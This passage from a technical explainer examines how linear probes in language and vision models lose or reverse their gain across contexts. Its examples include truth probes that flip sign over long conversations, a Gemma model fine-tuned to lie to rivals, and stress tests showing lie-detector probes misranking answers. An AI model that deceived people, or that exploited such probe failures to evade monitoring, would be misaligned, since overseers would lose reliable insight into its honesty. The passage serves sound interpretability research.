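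The evidence on where these XORs come from is mixed. Marks shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B and found that the probe for the XOR no longer beat 75%, the accuracy a probe can get by detecting whether either feature is present, which suggests that training produces the XORs. However, in another experiment from the same discussion, random networks produced readable XORs when their inputs had some redundancy. When someone repeated the test on another model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in place of negation, the probes got above 90% for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR.

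One reply proves that a network can't represent all the XORs, because an activation needs on the order of 2^(n/2) entries to make every XOR of n features linearly readable. Llama-2-13B's activations have 5,120 entries, which is enough for about 24 features.

Commenters also disagree about whether the problem is new. One regards it as ordinary spurious correlation, since a and "a XOR b" are correlated in the training data. Marks accepts that description but thinks the number of possible combinations makes the problem much harder to fix with more varied data. Either way, the practical step in a calibration is to measure the gain for a at both values of any feature b that is likely to change in use.

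### Two and three in pictures

The same question arises for image models, where the second feature can be the kind of picture. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector) to see whether going from two to three changes the activation in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

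Editing a photograph of a handwritten 2 into a 3 would change its strokes, so the researchers matched existing images instead. Within each kind, they took 100 images of 2s and 100 of 3s and computed their activations. An algorithm then paired each 2 with a different 3 to minimize the total distance between paired activations. Images with similar activations should also be similar in style, angle and so on.

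Matching makes the individual differences less noisy, but it can't change their average. Adding up "three minus two" over all the pairs gives the sum of the threes minus the sum of the twos, whichever images are paired. If the threes in a dataset also happen to have thicker strokes, that effect stays in the average, whereas the Spanish edits would have removed it.

Sonthalia and colleagues then measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference, leaving that pair out of the average. For comparisons across kinds, they used the average from one kind and the pairs from another. These are the mean cosines for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions:

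| Direction from | Dots | Fingers | Digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

All of these cosines are significantly higher than those for random pairs of images. In a model trained on labelled images, the cosines within a kind were 0.45 to 0.59, but 8 of the 12 across kinds were indistinguishable from chance. Over all 46 encoders, the change from two to three had a consistent direction in 100% of tests within a kind and 46.9% of tests across kinds. The result depends heavily on the concept. Across kinds, 99.3% of tests were significant for dog to horse, but only 18.3% for dry to wet.

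A probe's gain can differ greatly between kinds of picture even when the cosine is significant. If the change from two to three is about equally long in each kind of picture, a probe along CLIP's direction for fingers would respond to spheres with about a third of its gain on fingers (0.25 ÷ 0.74), and to dots with about a ninth.

Probes also transferred more accurately in encoders whose directions were more consistent across kinds, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for the change from two to three. That test used ten images of the new kind to reset the probe's offset to the midpoint between two and three, so it checked only whether the direction transferred.

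Fitting one probe on all four kinds of picture could even out the gain, as it does for negation, but this wouldn't prove that the network has a shared representation of "three". Suppose the four directions are perpendicular and equally long. A probe that sums them has the same gain on each kind, even though it is four separate detectors added together. Its noise is twice that of a single detector, and its gain would be zero on a fifth kind of picture whose direction is perpendicular to the other four.

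## Factuality across a conversation: when context reverses a probe

A truth probe's gain can change sign even if the statement contains no "not". Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a probe that scored correct answers above incorrect ones, then applied it at successive points in long conversations (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). By the end, incorrect answers about the topic under discussion often scored higher than correct ones, while correct answers about basic science still scored higher than incorrect ones.

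### Finding a factuality direction

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "yes" was correct for half of them. They filled in the model's answer themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict whether the filled-in answer was correct, and kept the rest for testing.

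The two versions of a question are a counterfactual pair in which the answer goes from false to true. The swap also changes the word, but over a balanced set any constant effect of "Yes" on the score cancels. Lampinen and colleagues summarise the pairs as

margin = Σ [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)]

where φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions. Dividing the margin by the number of questions gives the gain per flip from false to true, so a negative margin means that the gain has changed sign.

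They trained their first probe only on questions with no preceding conversation. They then tested it on a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly. The probe's margin shrank after the declaration and turned negative after the two wrong answers. Gemma's accuracy on general facts also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe may have been tracking the answer the context called for, which is usually the true one.

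To separate the two, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, labelled according to the real facts. The main conversation results below use this more robust probe. They chose its layer partly by how well it classified general facts within the test conversations, which makes the stability of those facts slightly less impressive. However, the pattern appeared as soon as factuality became readable, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted through the later layers.

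### Which answers flipped

Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations that Gemma had not written as if it had produced the replies, and asked their questions at different points. One conversation was part of a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

The margin for general facts stayed positive in both conversations, and the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way:

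| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The questions about consciousness include "Do you experience qualia?", for which the "factual" answer is no. People could dispute that label, but the chakras conversation has clearer answers and gave the same result. The question sets may be small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras.

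The margin changed similarly when Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma the user's turns from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, so the reversal doesn't depend on replaying someone else's words. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for.

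The change was also partly reversible. In one exchange added to the chakras conversation, the user reveals that the model is under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. After this exchange, the margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, while Gemma's accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

Stories affected Gemma's scores much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write two stories, edited them by hand and presented each as Gemma's reply to a user who had asked for it. After the story about a civilisation inside the sun, Gemma's scores for questions on that subject barely changed. The story about a conscious language model named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect.

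Among smaller models, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because it follows context less well. Qwen3 14B showed the reversal on opposite day, but it was unsuitable for testing the longer conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a preceding conversation.

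### Separating a moved offset from a reversed gain

Suppose a correct answer scores 2 at the start of a conversation and −2 ten turns later. The offset may have moved, lowering the score of every answer, or the gain may have changed sign. Inserting both the correct and the incorrect answer at several turns tells these apart. Here are two invented conversations:

| Turn | Offset moves: correct, incorrect | Difference | Gain reverses: correct, incorrect | Difference |
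|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, −2 | 4 | 2, −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0, −4 | 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −2, −6 | 4 | −2, 2 | −4 |

The correct answer has the same scores in both conversations, so we have to use the difference to tell whether only the offset moved or the gain reversed. Subtracting a new constant corrects the readings if only the offset moved, but no constant can correct them if the gain reversed.

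For the consciousness conversation, Lampinen and colleagues plotted the scores for correct and incorrect answers separately. They found that all the scores had shifted somewhat towards "non-factual" and that the correct answers now scored below the incorrect ones.

In other cases, the main problem can be a shift in the probe's offset. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted truth probes on plain statements and applied them to statements in chat format. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the format shifted the scores, but the probe still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92. To compare models, they rescaled each probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, which corrects both offset and gain. For example, if false statements average −3 and true ones average 1, a raw score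 of −1 becomes 0.5.

A gain can also change without reversing. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the difference between activations for true and false completions of the same statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Across four models, the difference vectors with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in middle layers, but never identical. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the vector's direction more than passages that agreed with it.

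Context also changed the vector's length. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it multiplied the squared length by 1.18 on average for a set of geographical claims, which makes the vector roughly 1.09 times as long. A probe's gain can still fall if the vector also turns. With a 60° turn, a probe pointing along the original direction would have only 1.09 × cos 60° = 0.54 times its original gain, and with a turn of more than 90° its gain would be negative.

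### A different target

The pairs can't rule out the alternative explanation that the probe tracks what is true for the role the model is playing. Whether the gain has reversed depends on which target the researcher chooses. At turn 10 of the second invented conversation, replacing the incorrect answer with the correct one changes the score by −4. If the target is truth in the world, the gain is −4 per flip. If the target is truth for a character who believes the opposite, the same replacement turns a right answer into a wrong one. The target then changes by −1 flip, and the gain is −4 ÷ −1 = 4, as it was at the start.

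Several of the Gemma results fit this account. In the debate, the margin changed with the speaker. It stayed stable for general facts that the role did not require the model to deny, and an openly fictional story had little effect on it. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play interpretation over the idea that the model's underlying knowledge changed.

However, the answer that is true for the role is usually also the answer the model is about to give. After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong, so a probe for the expected reply and a probe for the role's truth would give the same readings. Training on opposite day removes one form of this overlap, but a role can create the same expectation without explicit instruction.

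Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why, in general, a fit cannot settle this. In his game, a prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe fitted only on those prompts could be measuring either. With rivals the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is always 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

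In a version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu had trained to lie to rivals, the final-layer probe detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

A test needs cases in which a character's belief differs from the expected reply. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes sets of cases close to this. In one set, the character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but has no instruction to say so. All but one of the earlier probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B still tended to rank the true answer higher. In another set, the user asks for an answer in square brackets, and the two options are a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]". All but one of the probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on this set, so they mostly ranked the wrong answer in the requested format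 higher.

In those tests, compliance distorted the probes' readings more than a character's belief did. This makes it more plausible that some reversals reflect the reply expected in that context. But the tests used other probes and single exchanges, so what happened in Gemma's conversations remains uncertain.

Sturgeon and colleagues give another reason to doubt that role-play always changes the probe's reading. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and tested false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim, accepted by Darwin's contemporaries, that an ether carries light. The model played the characters convincingly, yet these statements still scored close to other falsehoods. But they lost less of their score than falsehoods the person would have rejected, so the role had some effect.

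Even fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the scores of falsehoods the character believes by only 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

The disagreement with the Gemma results may arise because a prompt naming a character differs from a conversation in which the model has apparently defended a view for several turns. The position of the statements is a less likely reason, since Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results whether they put them in the user's message or the model's. Testing both kinds of context on the same model with the same probe would help.

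### Steering at different points

Lampinen and colleagues also fitted a direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". With no conversation in the prompt, adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes". Adding it still pushed Gemma towards "Yes" after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it pushed Gemma towards "No" on the chakra questions.

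The vector is the same each time, so the reversal must come from how the rest of the network responds to it. The experiment shows that a steering direction checked at the start of a conversation can later have the opposite effect. It doesn't test whether the factuality readings affect the answers, because it uses a different direction at a different token.

### When the answer is out of date but the reading isn't

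In Gemma's conversations, the probe readings and the answers changed together. They diverge in *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies users who change their minds. A user might first prefer visual learning and later switch to reading, and the model must then state the current preference. Guo and colleagues built 1,200 such dialogues about food, music and learning styles, each with one to six outdated values.

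Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value of a user's preference in 471 dialogues and an outdated value in 589. Accuracy fell from 47.1% with one outdated value to 31.7% with six. Many errors followed a late remark that the user was "still thinking about" an old choice, which a reader could take as a renewed preference. In a follow-up, the remark said explicitly that the old value was no longer current. Moving it closer to the question still raised the rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, so ambiguous wording isn't the whole cause.

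Guo and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the final-layer activation at the point where the model answers. The probe assigns a probability to each of the 21 possible values, and they tested it only on held-out dialogues. When the model answered with an outdated value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% with shuffled labels. After adjusting for prompt length, the probability was about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the signal for the current value was weaker but still easy to read.

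A probe can read a value that the model doesn't use, as with the least-squares probe for belief states. Guo and colleagues therefore changed the activations too. At the final layer, they added the difference between the probe's weights for the current and outdated values, which corrected many more errors than adding a random vector of the same length. In the middle layers, this had almost no effect. Because they used the right answer to choose the vector and added it just before the output, the result shows that the answer can still change late in the model, but it doesn't show where the mistake began.

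A second intervention gives better evidence about the mistake. The researchers used a simple program to locate the outdated and current values in the text, then shifted the model's attention from the outdated values to the current one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 395 of 467 outdated answers and preserved all the correct ones. The current value was therefore available to the model, but the model often failed to select it.

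How each probe was fitted may explain why one followed the answers and the other didn't. Guo and colleagues' training dialogues included hundreds in which the current value and the model's answer differed, so a probe that copied the answer would have fitted them badly. In the Gemma study, only the opposite-day examples separated truth from the expected answer.

These probabilities don't measure a gain, however. That would require pairs of dialogues that differ only in the final update, with the question placed at several distances from it. The distance could matter a great deal. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the average probability of the current value on failed dialogues fell from 0.81 just after the update to 0.35 at the final question.

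### Recalibrating within each context

The most direct way to handle a changing gain is to remeasure it at the turn where the probe's reading is in doubt. One would insert a correct answer into one copy of the conversation and an incorrect answer into another, so that neither affects later turns in the original, and compare their scores.

These answers must be about the same topic as the reading. After the chakras conversation, a pair of answers about sound in a vacuum would have given a positive gain and hidden the reversal. But someone who already knows the correct answers about the topic has less need of a probe. The gain would also have to be measured often, because in the debate it changed sign from one message to the next. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question may change the role the model is playing.

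Refitting the probe in each context is riskier than rescaling it, because the refitted probe can end up measuring something different. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of a system prompt for the secret-bit game on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted on each variant's ally prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival prompts, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the variant with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally example correctly, but on the same rival examples the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the fixed probe's was 0.986. Checking accuracy on held-out ally examples therefore wouldn't have shown which probe to trust.

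Refitting a probe can work better than keeping the original. When Jayabahu moved probes from prompts that stated the bit to prompts where the model had to work it out, one fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. But more relevant training data doesn't always give a better probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes fitted on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark generally did worse on such questions than probes fitted on simple facts.

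### Fitting on varied contexts

The strongest evidence is for fitting probes on contexts where truth doesn't match the features that usually accompany it. In the version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals, a probe fitted on both ally and rival contexts had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.006 for the ally-only probe. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the mixed probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may just have recovered a copy of it.

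von Klinski and colleagues tested the approach on 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed the model's ordinary answer and its in-character answer after the same character prompt, so that the prompt couldn't give the label away. On Llama 3.3 70B, earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.325 and 0.901. Their own probe, fitted on affirmative statements, negated statements and questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer, reached 0.976.

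*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that fitting a probe on varied data helps. A probe fitted only on lies from situations where the usual expectation of honesty is reversed had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, but a probe fitted on all the kinds together did well on each.

The Gemma study limits how far one can generalise from these successes. Its opposite-day examples closely resemble von Klinski and colleagues' questions with forced wrong answers, yet its probe reversed over a conversation. von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their probe might also reverse over a longer conversation. The obvious next step is to add whole conversations to the training data, label them by the facts rather than the role, and hold some out for testing.

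### Restricting the probe to tested contexts

A narrower option is to use the probe only for combinations of subject, layer and format where someone has checked it. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe transferred to chat format at layer 56 of Llama but did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30. The Gemma results for general facts and the sun story suggest that some contexts are fairly safe, though they come from a handful of conversations.

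Limiting the length of the conversation isn't enough to prevent reversals. The probe fitted without opposite-day examples reversed within three short exchanges, and the more robust probe changed sign in the debate whenever the speaker changed.
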